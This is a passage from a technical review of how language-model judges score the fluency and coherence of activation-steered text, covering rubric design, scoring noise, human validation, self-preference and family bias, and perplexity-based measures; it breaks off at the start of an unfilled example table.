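The prompt hides the request and the target for the same reason that *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* first showed its human raters the response alone: other qualities can affect a fluency score. Hu and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They damaged 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways, each of which should lower some scores and leave others unchanged. In one example, a summary of a conversation about tablets reports advice to avoid Apple, and the altered version calls Apple the best brand. The altered summary is still good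 English, but changes of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's fluency scores by an average of 2.80 on a five-point scale, nearly as much as spelling mistakes did (3.27). Only a comparison with the source reveals the false claim, so the source probably affected the fluency score. Telling GPT-3.5 to rely solely on the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently.

The *AXBENCH* judge cannot make this mistake because it is not given a source or request to compare with the text. It also cannot lower its score because the target concept appears in an odd place, unless the sentence itself becomes unnatural.

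The drawback is that the judge can't detect some kinds of incoherence. A fluent reply in French to a question in English could get full marks, and so could an answer that changes the facts it was supposed to summarise. It is less clear whether the judge would catch contradictions within the text, like the one in the Finnair summary. They appear in the text it reads, but the prompt doesn't mention logic, and "awkward transitions" is the only fault it lists that concerns how sentences fit together.

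### What a drop means on different scales

Other studies use longer scales and ask the judge to consider several qualities at once:

| Study | Scale | What the judge receives | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fluency, 0 to 2 | Text only | Bad grammar, unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, repetition |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Coherence, 1 to 5 | Request and text | Bad grammar or word choice, poor organisation, undeveloped topics, failure to address the task |
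| *Steer Like the LLM* | Coherence, 0 to 100 | Question and text | Invalid language, rambling, misunderstanding the question, hallucination |

Sprejer and colleagues adapted their scale from one for grading written English tests, and its descriptions still refer to a "test-taker". The lowest score covers empty answers, random words and memorised answers on another subject, so perfect English about the wrong topic can get the same score as random words. Some descriptions are also hard to apply to a steered model because they depend on whether the writer went off-task on purpose.

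Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's average coherence from 4.57 to 2.24 and the larger model's from 4.95 to 3.89. These drops could reflect ungrammatical sentences, missing structure or answers that ignored the question, but the judge returned only a number, with no explanation that might show which fault it found.

The accuracy results help to show that the damage was real. Auto Steer reduced the smaller model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 64 to 46 per cent. Responses with coherence scores near 1 were correct 30 to 35 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, while those with a score of 5 were correct 70 to 90 per cent of the time. However, the two measures are not fully independent, because Sprejer and colleagues counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, and such responses were often incoherent.

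A mixed scale can also penalise the target behaviour itself. The 14 behaviours in the study included being concise and being "misleading and ambiguous", but a 5 for coherence requires well-developed topics and completely clear ideas, so a model could lose points for following the steering perfectly. Sprejer and colleagues argue that the steering mechanism caused most of the damage, because prompting the smaller model for the same behaviours left coherence at 4.62. However, prompting also changed its behaviour much less. The average behaviour score was 2.78 without intervention, 2.98 with prompting and 3.34 with Auto Steer. The argument would be stronger if both methods had changed the target behaviours by the same amount.

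*Steer Like the LLM* uses a finer scale, from 0 to 100, but describes only 0, 50 and 100, so the judge has no written guidance on how a 70 differs from an 80. *AXBENCH* describes every step of its scale, although each step covers a wide range of quality. Converting all the scores to percentages would not make them comparable, because a drop of half the range takes a response from almost perfect text to awkward phrasing on the *AXBENCH* scale, but from an accurate, clear answer to a rambling one on the 100-point scale.

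### Scoring the same text again

A judge is reliable, in the narrow sense of repeatable, if it gives the same text the same score each time. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, measured this while steering GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B away from toxic language. They avoided perplexity because they had chosen prompts to provoke toxic replies, which can raise perplexity for reasons unrelated to fluency. Instead, they had GPT-4o-mini rate random samples of 250 outputs from 0 to 2. Krippendorff's alpha over three runs was 0.77. If chance disagreement were 50 per cent, this would mean that two runs differed on about one text in nine.

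Even with its temperature set to 0, so that it always picks the most probable token, the judge can rate the same text differently from one run to the next. Small rounding differences in a hosted model's calculations can change which token is most probable, and one different word early in an explanation can lead to a different rating.

This noise hardly matters for averages. If one text in nine moved by a single point, up or down at random, the average over 250 texts would typically change by only about 0.02 between runs. Goyal and colleagues found that strong, constant steering made almost all of GPT-2's outputs non-fluent, while Gemma's stayed about as fluent as its unsteered text. Random disagreement between runs could not produce that contrast. But an error rate of one in nine would be substantial for a filter that accepts or rejects individual texts.

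Rating each text several times reduces this noise but doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. For example, a judge that gives every text a 2 is perfectly repeatable, but its scores don't distinguish fluent, coherent texts from poor ones.

### How closely judges agree with people

Researchers usually test a judge's validity, meaning whether its score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure, against human ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which reuses the *AXBENCH* judge prompts, describes how those prompts were checked this way. Five people each scored 30 steered texts from six methods applied to Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the human raters, and 0.57 among the raters.

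On these figures, the judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does. A standard correction for noise in human ratings divides the judge's correlation by the square root of the correlation between human raters. The result, 0.58/√0.57 ≈ 0.77, estimates the judge's correlation with the average rating of a very large group of people.

Thirty texts per rater are too few to support a stronger conclusion. For one rater, a correlation of 0.58 over 30 texts has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.78. The judge could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than a human rater, and the difference between 0.58 and 0.57 is too small to interpret. The mixture of methods also makes agreement easier. If one method mostly produces gibberish and another mostly good prose, a judge that can only tell those two apart will still correlate fairly well with human ratings.

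The figures also don't separate the three qualities that *AXBENCH* rates, so agreement on fluency alone could be much lower, as it was in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* (0.194 over single texts).

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested its judge more thoroughly, but on analogy quality rather than fluency. Fifteen people rated 90 texts using the judge's exact rubric, without knowing which were steered, prompted or plain literal answers. The paper averaged each text's ratings before computing correlations, so the 1,318 ratings counted as 90 observations. Human ratings of analogy quality correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy score as with its fluency or instruction-following score. This shows that the judge was not just giving high scores to well-written text. A similar test for fluency would check whether human fluency ratings correlate more strongly with the judge's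 fluency score than with its relevance score.

It also helps if the human raters agree closely with one another. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967. When raters are that consistent, any large disagreement with a judge is probably due to error in the judge's scores, whereas at a correlation of 0.57 it could easily come from the raters.

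A judge can also rank texts correctly while giving them the wrong scores. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with 16 human experts on a scale from 1 to 5. For the quality of an answer's justification, the rank correlation was 0.915, but the judge's scores averaged 3.30 and the experts' averaged 4.45. A judge like this would be good at comparing steering methods, but a rule that rejected every answer the judge scored below 4 would discard many that the experts liked.

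Many steering studies don't run this kind of check. Hundia and colleagues considered GPT-4o-mini reliable after looking through some of its scores themselves. Sprejer and colleagues adapted a test-grading scale and cite its strong correlation with human judgments, but they removed one level, merged two others and shortened the descriptions. They also used it to grade steered models instead of people taking a test. The correlation may not hold after these changes, and they list human validation as future work.

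### Cut-off endings, formatting and failed parses

Some errors come from how researchers prepare the text and process the scores. Length limits, for instance, leave many texts unfinished. Wu and colleagues stop generation at 128 tokens. They instruct the judge to ignore completeness, but one of their printed examples, a formatted list cut off by the limit, got a 1 for fluency. They do not print the judge's explanation, so the score could reflect the missing ending, the formatting or the writing itself.

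Penalties for unfinished text would distort comparisons because steering can change how long answers are. Suppose a judge takes one point off half of all cut-off texts, and steering raises the share of answers that reach the limit from 40 to 90 per cent. The average fluency score would fall by 0.25 even if the writing were just as good. Goyal and colleagues limited the outputs in their toxicity test to 20 tokens. Outputs from almost any method would reach that limit, so the penalty would lower all methods' scores by about the same amount.

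Formatting can have a similar effect. Chat models mark headings and lists with symbols such as hashes and asterisks, which a website turns into formatting but a judge receives as raw characters. If steering makes a model use more lists, its fluency score may fall for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid this by removing the symbols from both the steered and unsteered text before scoring.

Failed parses are a problem when the program replaces them with a real score. In the procedure that Hundia and colleagues use, a missing rating becomes a 0 whatever the scale. For fluency, 0 is the worst possible score. On their hallucination scale it means that the answer is entirely accurate, and on their corrigibility scale it means that the answer is neutral. The same technical failure can therefore make one text look broken and another look perfect. Four failures among 32 well-written responses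 would be enough to discard a steering strength. (It would take five under a slightly different version of the rule that appears elsewhere in the paper.)

Misread ratings are harder to notice. If a judge ends its answer with "1 out of 2" instead of putting the rating in brackets, a program that takes the last number will record a 2. Researchers can reduce both problems by accepting only the requested format, recording anything else as missing, and reporting how often that happens for each steering method and strength.

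### Crowding at one score

Judges can show the same ceiling effect as human raters. Sprejer and colleagues' larger model averaged 4.95 out of 5 both without steering and with prompting, which left almost no room on the scale for improvement. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* found only moderate rank correlation between the judge and the experts on one quality, where both gave nearly everything a top score.

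Scores can also cluster in the middle of the scale. The judge in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* gave most texts a 1 for fluency on a three-point scale, where a 1 can mean anything from a single clumsy phrase to noticeable errors throughout. Steering could therefore make the writing considerably worse without changing the score.

Crowding matters less when researchers use a judge only to find settings where the output has broken down. Hundia and colleagues report that, for most combinations of layer and strength, either very few responses or a large majority were non-fluent, so moving the cut-off slightly would have changed little. A three-point scale is good enough for finding such settings, but not for deciding which of two mostly fluent methods produces better text.

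### Padding and shuffled sentences

The damaged texts that Hu and colleagues created also show which faults a judge overlooks. These are GPT-3.5's average drops on the score that each kind of damage should have lowered:

| Damage | Score | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable connecting words | Coherence | 0.05 |
| Sentences in a different order | Coherence | 0.15 |
| Redundant phrases | Fluency | 0.20 |
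| Unusual word order | Fluency | 1.30 |
| Spelling mistakes | Fluency | 3.27 |

GPT-3.5 responded strongly to errors within words but barely to faults in how sentences fit together. This is a serious weakness in a judge of coherence, because human annotators agreed that changing the connecting words or the sentence order should lower the coherence score.

The added repetition that the judge missed was padding, such as "cheaper at a lower price", not loops. Human annotators also tended to overlook it, even though the definition of fluency explicitly mentioned redundancy, so a comparison with human ratings would not have exposed the problem.

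GPT-3.5 is now an old model, so these figures do not show how a current judge would behave. In 2024, the stronger GPT-4 responded better to the intended damage but was worse at ignoring damage that should not have affected a score. In the example from Hundia and colleagues, a later judge gave an obvious loop a 0, but that one example does not show how it would score a padded sentence.

Researchers can run the same kind of test on any new judge before using it. They could take good unsteered answers, repeat one sentence once, twice and four times, and check whether the fluency score falls each time. They could test coherence the same way by shuffling more and more sentences. Because they add the damage themselves, they know which version should score worse and don't need human raters.

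### Rubric repairs in 2026

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, rewrote the *AXBENCH* rubrics to deal with several of these errors. They were studying how language models represent analogies, such as the one between argument and war, and used steering to check that their vectors captured the right concepts. In their fluency prompt, they ask the judge to rate a complete response instead of a sentence fragment, and tell it not to penalise text that a token limit may have cut off.

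The original rubric gives "repetitive" text as an example of a 0, which could apply to a readable list whose items all begin the same way. In the new rubric, text that loops a phrase gets a 0, and otherwise natural text with noticeable repetition gets a 1. The judge must also put its rating on the last line in an exact format, which should reduce parsing errors.

The repaired rubric gives a 0 to any text that stops in the middle of a word, because it treats this as a sign that generation failed. But an ordinary token limit can also cut a word short, since models often split long or rare words into several tokens. If this happened to one in ten otherwise perfect responses, average fluency would fall from 2 to 1.8. Steering towards technical vocabulary could make it more common. Cowley and colleagues combine fluency with two other ratings in a harmonic mean, so a response could score 0 overall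 because of where the limit fell. Deleting an unfinished last word before scoring would prevent this.

Cowley and colleagues also include the user's request in the fluency prompt. This lets the judge check that the response is in the right language, but it means relevance can again affect the fluency score. The prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the response is on topic, but this kind of instruction made little difference to GPT-3.5.

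Hundia and colleagues revised the scales for the target effect. On the original 0-to-10 scale for short-sighted choices, a neutral answer could get the same score as one that favoured the long term. Their version runs from −5 to 5, with 0 for answers that take no clear position, but the judge didn't always follow it. When they asked the unsteered model to choose between a small reward now and a larger one in a year, it said that it did not want or need rewards. The judge gave this answer −5, the score for a clear long-term preference, instead of 0. Errors like this in the baseline make steering look more effective than it is.

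More detailed wording may also change the scores less than researchers expect. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five descriptions of each quality, ranging from little more than its name to a full list of scoring levels, and the resulting scores were highly correlated. The judge seemed to rely mainly on what it already associated with words such as "fluency". Researchers could test a revised rubric on a newer judge by using the old and new rubrics to score the same texts, including complete answers and copies cut off at different points. If the new instructions about endings work, each cut-off copy should get about the same fluency score as the complete answer.

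## Biases a judge shares with the steered model

A better rubric does little to correct errors that come from the judge's own training. Language models tend to give higher scores to text that resembles their own. In steering studies, the judge may be related to the steered model, or may have written the data used to make the steering vector. It can then score texts consistently and follow its instructions, but still favour some outputs for reasons other than quality.

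Researchers measure the quality cost of steering by subtracting the steered text's score from the unsteered baseline's. If the judge adds an undeserved bonus to text it favours, then

measured cost = true cost + (bonus for unsteered text − bonus for steered text)

A bonus of the same size for both cancels out. It distorts the result only if steering changes it, which can happen in four ways:

| Source of the bonus | What steering does to it | Measured cost |
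|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training examples | Steered text picks up the judge's style and gains the bonus | Too low |
| The judge and the steered model belong to one family | Steered text looks less like the family's usual writing and loses the bonus | Too high |
| The judge favours predictable text | Stock phrases gain, unusual words lose | Too low for bland text, too high for unusual styles |
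| The judge favours certain views | Text moves towards or away from those views | Too low if towards, too high if away |

The experiments measured these preferences on ordinary model output, not activation-steered text. Applying their results to steering is therefore an inference, and the effects on steered text could be larger or smaller.

### A judge that wrote the training examples

Wu and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o-mini to write *AXBENCH*'s training data and to judge the results. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers. A difference-of-means vector from this data contains the concept plus any other consistent difference between the two models' writing. For example, GPT-4o-mini was told to write plain text and Gemma was not, so the vector may also push Gemma away from headings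 and lists. Any shift towards GPT-4o-mini's habits could raise the scores it gives.

The data could also have the opposite effect. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to bring in the concept even if the overall meaning was "not fully coherent", so methods that learn from its answers may pick up some incoherence.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of overlap with fine-tuning. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of two smaller models (the students) on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers in pairs. The leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student compared with the other judge. If the students are equally good, a score of 20 per cent means each judge picks its own student 60 per cent of the time.

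For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6 per cent with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4 per cent with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent with GPT-4o and Llama. The score depends on disagreement between judges, so the last result could mean either that GPT-4o and Llama are impartial or that they favour the same style.

In further tests of the GPT-4o and Gemini students, leakage was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the data:

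| Relation of the data writer to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The result also depended on the training method. Fine-tuning on the answers gave the 23.6 per cent, training on the large models' choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2 per cent, and putting four example answers in the prompt gave −2.7 per cent.

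If steering follows the same pattern, *AXBENCH*'s fine-tuned models gain the most from the overlap and its prompted models the least, because a prompted Gemma keeps its own writing style. On the overall score, which runs from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741 and difference-of-means steering 0.239. In that case, leakage can't explain why prompting came first, and may make its lead look smaller than it is. Leakage could explain some of difference-of-means steering's lead over sparse autoencoder features, which averaged 0.165. These features are directions that a separate network finds in the activations without using GPT-4o-mini's answers.

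Leakage can occur even when the judge cannot identify the text's source. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers came from its own student, it was right only 52 per cent of the time. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart did so with 82.4 per cent accuracy, so the training data had left a recognisable style. Leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. This remedy would not work for measuring steering damage, because the rewrite would also repair the broken sentences.

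Text from the judge's model family can also enter a steered model's training data in less obvious ways. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model with a separate input for steering signals and trained it partly on 140 million tokens of steered conversations. They preferred GPT-4.1-mini for writing these conversations, so comparisons between their model and activation steering should use a judge from outside the GPT family.

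### A judge from the same family

In an earlier paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between their own news summaries and summaries by people or by one another. If two models are both impartial, and GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60 per cent chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own 40 per cent. But the two figures added up to more than 100 per cent for every pair of models.

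Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy, and that models fine-tuned to recognise their own text better favoured it more. When the researchers labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the labels on one of two datasets. A judge should therefore never see which model or method produced a text.

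Using a different model from the same family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four families, with two sizes of model in each so that no judge scored its own answers. They point out an easy mistake in measuring the bias. A Qwen judge that prefers Qwen's answers to everyone else's may simply be right, and Qwen's answers were in fact the strongest. The fair comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

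| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Yi's judge was biased toward Yi's answers. It chose them slightly less than half the time, but they got little support elsewhere. The increases in support, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, remained after controlling for length, similarity of style and the preferences of people who did not know the source of each answer.

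Other recent results are mixed on whether judges favor their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did, though that average includes judges ranking their own answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. Its GPT-5.4 judge gave GPT-5.4's descriptions of model components an average score of 0.48, while its Gemini judge gave them 0.58.

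A model's family name is also only a rough guide to which models it resembles. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similarly 39 models and nine judges answered multiple-choice questions, including how often they chose the same wrong answers, and corrected for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between marks and resemblance was 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for each model's true accuracy. The effect on fluency scores may be weaker, because these judges rated correctness, where a shared misconception can directly cause a wrong mark.

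In a steering study, a judge that favors text from its own model family would mostly inflate the scores of the unsteered baseline. As steering gets stronger, the text looks less like the family's normal output, so this advantage shrinks and the judge's score falls faster than the text's quality. Prompted text probably keeps more of the advantage than heavily steered text, so the bias would also make prompting look better by comparison. In the emotion study by Diallo and colleagues, the same model wrote the texts and rated their comprehensibility.

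*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used a Qwen2.5 judge to score a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. With prompting, the Qwen model scored highest of the three on personality traits (85.8, against 75.2 for Llama and 70.4 for Gemma) but lowest on emotions (66.3, against 74.3 for Llama and 76.7 for Gemma). These scores show no obvious bias toward the judge's own model family, but the models may differ in real ability, and only a second judge scoring the same texts could separate bias from ability.

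The study's main finding is less likely to come from an effect specific to Qwen. On *AXBENCH*, the study's new method beat the next-best steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 points on all three models, and such an effect could not produce that lead on Llama and Gemma.

A fluency bias in the judge could inflate that study's target effects for personality and emotion. For both, the study reports the highest target effect among settings where fluency and relevance each exceed 85 per cent. If the judge scored a model's fluency too high, the model could pass that test at a higher steering strength, and readers would see a stronger target effect instead of better fluency.

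*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, which introduces the SteerScope benchmark, uses models from three developers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the training examples and steering prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated concept, relevance and fluency, and the steered models were from the Gemma family. This removes the direct overlap in *AXBENCH*, but models from different companies may still resemble each other, and the judge may still prefer predictable text in general.

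### A preference for predictable text

A judge may favour its own writing because that writing is easy for it to predict. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' choices with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred another model's.

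The 52-point gap probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88 per cent of these pairs, so many of the remaining votes may have been close calls or mistakes that even an impartial judge would often disagree with.

Wataoka and colleagues could not get perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the perplexity explanation on open models. Most of these models favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and to a similar degree whether or not the model had written it. In the four-family study, judges' average loss was 0.69 nats per token on text from their own family and 1.38 on text from other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61 per cent. Predictability may therefore account for much of family preference, though this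 result doesn't prove that it is the cause.

A judge's preferences depend on much more than how predictable the text is. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. Differences in perplexity would then account for at most about a sixth of the variation in preference.

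The direction of the judge's error on steered text depends on the steering target. Steering towards an old-fashioned prose style adds words to which the judge assigns low probability, so it could lower the fluency score of good writing. A few such words in a short answer can raise the average loss by nearly as much as the gap between same-family and other text. Steering that makes answers blander could raise the score instead. Obvious loops seem to be an exception, judging by their low coherence ratings in the experiment by Bhalla and colleagues.

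This preference also weakens the common practice of checking a judge's ratings against perplexity scores. The two may agree that one method produces better writing partly because both the judge and the perplexity scorer give higher scores to familiar phrasing, especially if they are the same model or closely related models.

### A slant on the content

When the steering target is a value or a persona, the judge may score the views instead of the writing. Suppose a model steered towards selfishness writes, "Share nothing. Your neighbour's hunger is not your problem." This is clear English, but a judge trained to be helpful and kind might label the phrasing harsh or unnatural and take a point off for fluency, which would look like damage from steering.

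The opposite error is to miss faults in agreeable text. Compare two invented outputs:

- "A good friend always tells the truth. That is why a good friend sometimes lies to you."
- "A good friend lies whenever it helps. That is why a good friend never lies to you."

Suppose a model produces one output when steered towards honesty and another when steered towards dishonesty, and both contradict themselves in the same way. A judge that finds the sentiment in the first output more familiar might miss its contradiction but catch the one in the second. Steering towards honesty would then appear to preserve coherence better than steering towards dishonesty.

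Indirect evidence suggests that content can affect scores for writing. For example, GPT-3.5's fluency scores dropped when Hu and colleagues altered facts. When Wu and colleagues asked their judge about both the instruction and the concept in one prompt, it usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction, so they wrote separate prompts. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), even strong judges remained susceptible to several of 12 biases, including those linked to length, authority, gender and race. That study measured changes in overall preference, not in fluency scores.

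The judge's model family can also affect how strong a persona appears. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares personality trait labels that a Gemini annotator and a Claude annotator gave to model answers. Switching from the Gemini annotator to the Claude one lowered the measured trait strengths of Gemini models by 0.025 on average and raised those of Claude models by 0.016, relative to GPT models. These shifts are small, but they were statistically significant for 17 of the 40 traits in Gemini models and 13 in Claude models. In persona steering, a biased judge could therefore distort the measured strength of the target persona as well as the measured loss of quality.

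The human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* checked the Qwen judge on steered text, but only for everyday topics. It can't show how the judge handles personality and emotion, where bias is more likely to matter.

### Testing for shared bias

The simplest check is to have judges from several families score the same texts. If the measured loss of quality is about the same across judges, a preference peculiar to one judge is unlikely to explain it. The mix of judges still matters, since changing it in the four-family study altered 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), having a model from another family audit a judge's answers worked better than using a larger model from the same family for three of the four biases tested.

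Agreement among judges from different model families doesn't rule out a bias they all share, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Measuring a judge's self-preference against other models has the same problem. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its reference judges, so a preference common to all three would not be measured as bias.

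The circuit-explanation study takes the lower of two judges' scores for each item, which stops either judge from inflating a result alone. But random disagreement between the judges then lowers the result. If two judges each give a random half of the texts a 1 and the rest a 2, both average 1.5, but the lower score averages 1.25. Scores would fall most for mildly damaged texts if judges disagree about those most.

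To test for a slant directly, researchers can write the same content in good and damaged prose and compare how far the score falls. These invented fluency scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, show two different problems:

| Content | Good prose | Damaged prose | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A view the judge dislikes | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| A view the judge finds familiar | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

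The judge detects damage well in text expressing the disliked view, but it also takes off 0.4 for the view itself. A steering study would count that 0.4 as lost quality. When the text expresses the familiar view, the judge scores good prose correctly but misses most of the damage. Testing only good prose would miss this second problem.

The damaged versions should include contradictions and loops as well as spelling mistakes, since judges catch some faults much more easily than others. If the judge or a related model writes the good versions, the test reintroduces the preference it was meant to detect.

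Researchers can also test a judge by writing matched pairs that express opposite values, like the two sentences about friendship, with the same length, structure and faults, and checking whether the scores differ. Comparing outputs from a model steered equally far in both directions is easier but less conclusive, because one direction may really do more damage. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, people found text steered towards disgust much harder to understand than text steered towards joy, so uneven scores between two directions don't prove that a judge is biased.

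Human ratings on a subset of outputs can show how far off the judge's scores are and help correct them. Li and colleagues tested several remedies for leakage. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set of examples reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but changing the judge's instructions did not reduce it (18.3).

A single correction for all steered text would not be enough, because the judge's bias may change with the target and the steering strength. If the gap between the judge's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 0.6, estimating the average gap to within 0.1 takes about 140 texts. Repeating this for two opposite values at five strengths each would take about 1,400 texts. The human raters should also hold a range of views on the values in question, or the correction could replace the judge's bias with theirs.

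## The measures compared on the same steered text

Checking a judge against human ratings is slow, so it would help to know when a faster measure gives the same results. Macocco and colleagues applied perplexity, the type-token ratio and a judge to the same outputs, and found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. In other steering studies, perplexity rose along with other signs of damage. The results most likely differ because the steering caused different kinds of damage.

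### Perplexity, word variety and a judge

Macocco and colleagues used SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3, each in a base version, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version. The targets were 60 concepts, such as carrots, socks and golf. For prompting, they told the model that it specialised in the concept. For fine-tuning, they trained it on 400 sentences that another language model had written about the concept.

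The three steering methods used the same sentences about the target concept, with sentences about other concepts for contrast. One method adds the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of sentences. Another adds a direction taken from a classifier that separates the two sets of activations, and the third fits a linear map that moves one set of activations onto the other. The models then answered short requests such as "Describe a sound" in up to 100 tokens.

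An OLMo2-32B judge rated fluency, concept and relevance from 0 to 2, using prompts adapted from *AXBENCH*. It gave its rating before any explanation, whereas Hu and colleagues got their best results with the explanation first. Macocco and colleagues found that putting the rating first improved agreement with human ratings, and it shortened each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

To check the judge, they divided 1,200 outputs among themselves and rated them without knowing which method had produced each one. Weighted kappa between the judge and the human raters was 0.62 for fluency, 0.78 for concept and 0.46 for relevance. On 30 further texts that all the raters scored, kappa between people averaged 0.82 across the three qualities, so the judge was a noisier rater than another person. Much of the disagreement about relevance came from 176 texts that people gave a 1 and the judge gave a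 2. In a typical case, the model had answered "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief".

They then averaged each measure for every combination of the eight model versions and six conditions (the five methods and no intervention). Across these 48 combinations, the rank correlation with judged fluency was 0.81 for the type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity.

Five of their printed texts show how this happens. The perplexities are theirs, and the type-token ratios come from counting the words:

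| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The loop is the only broken text, yet it has the best perplexity. A grammatical question that uses "carrot" in an unusual place and gives the scorer little context has the worst. The loop has by far the lowest type-token ratio. It also scored higher than the vitamin text on similarity to the word "carrot" (0.60 against 0.54), so a study that relied on that score and perplexity would rank the loop higher on both.

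Fine-tuned models often had high perplexity because their writing was more original. One described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Good and bad writing therefore appeared at both ends of the perplexity scale. A rank correlation detects only a steady rise or fall, so a correlation of 0 doesn't prove that perplexity is unrelated to fluency. If very low and very high perplexity both indicate damage, it could still be useful to set a lower and an upper limit.

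The scorer, OLMo2-13B, came from the same model family as the judge. A shared bias toward predictable text would have raised the correlation between the two measures, so the lack of correlation is more striking.

### How far the correlations reach

The type-token ratio did well partly because most of the damage was repetition. When steering succeeded, it tended to make the model repeat the target concept, and the judge's prompt lists "repetitive" text as an example of what should score 0. If steering had produced unrelated words or contradictions instead, the ratio would have stayed high while fluency or coherence fell. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect subtler damage from future methods. They also suggest that maximising the ratio might improve steering methods, but a method trained that way could raise it by adding unrelated words.

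The mixture of models may also have affected both correlations. Half of the 48 averages come from instruction-tuned models, which steering barely changed and whose fluency stayed close to the maximum. Their texts tended to be shorter, with a more varied vocabulary and higher perplexity. Short texts have higher type-token ratios even when quality is the same, so the difference between base and instruction-tuned models could account for part of the 0.81.

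The same contrast could hide a real relationship between perplexity and fluency. Suppose steering a base model raises its perplexity from 10 to 20 and lowers its fluency from 1.8 to 0.8. If the instruction-tuned models have a perplexity of 25 and a fluency of 2, the most fluent texts in the combined data have the highest perplexity, even though perplexity rises as fluency falls in the base model. Separate correlations for the two kinds of model would show whether this happened.

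If the 48 averages were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would run from about 0.7 to 0.9 for the type-token ratio and from about −0.3 to 0.3 for perplexity. The true uncertainty is larger because the same eight model versions appear six times each.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for judging individual texts. But perplexity failed in their correlation, which compares averages for models and methods, so that result doesn't support using it to compare models. Their evidence about individual texts is the examples printed in the paper.

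### Agreement on averages but not on texts

A high correlation between averages doesn't show that two measures agree about any particular text. In this invented example, two measures score four texts from each of three steering strengths:

| Strength and measure | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
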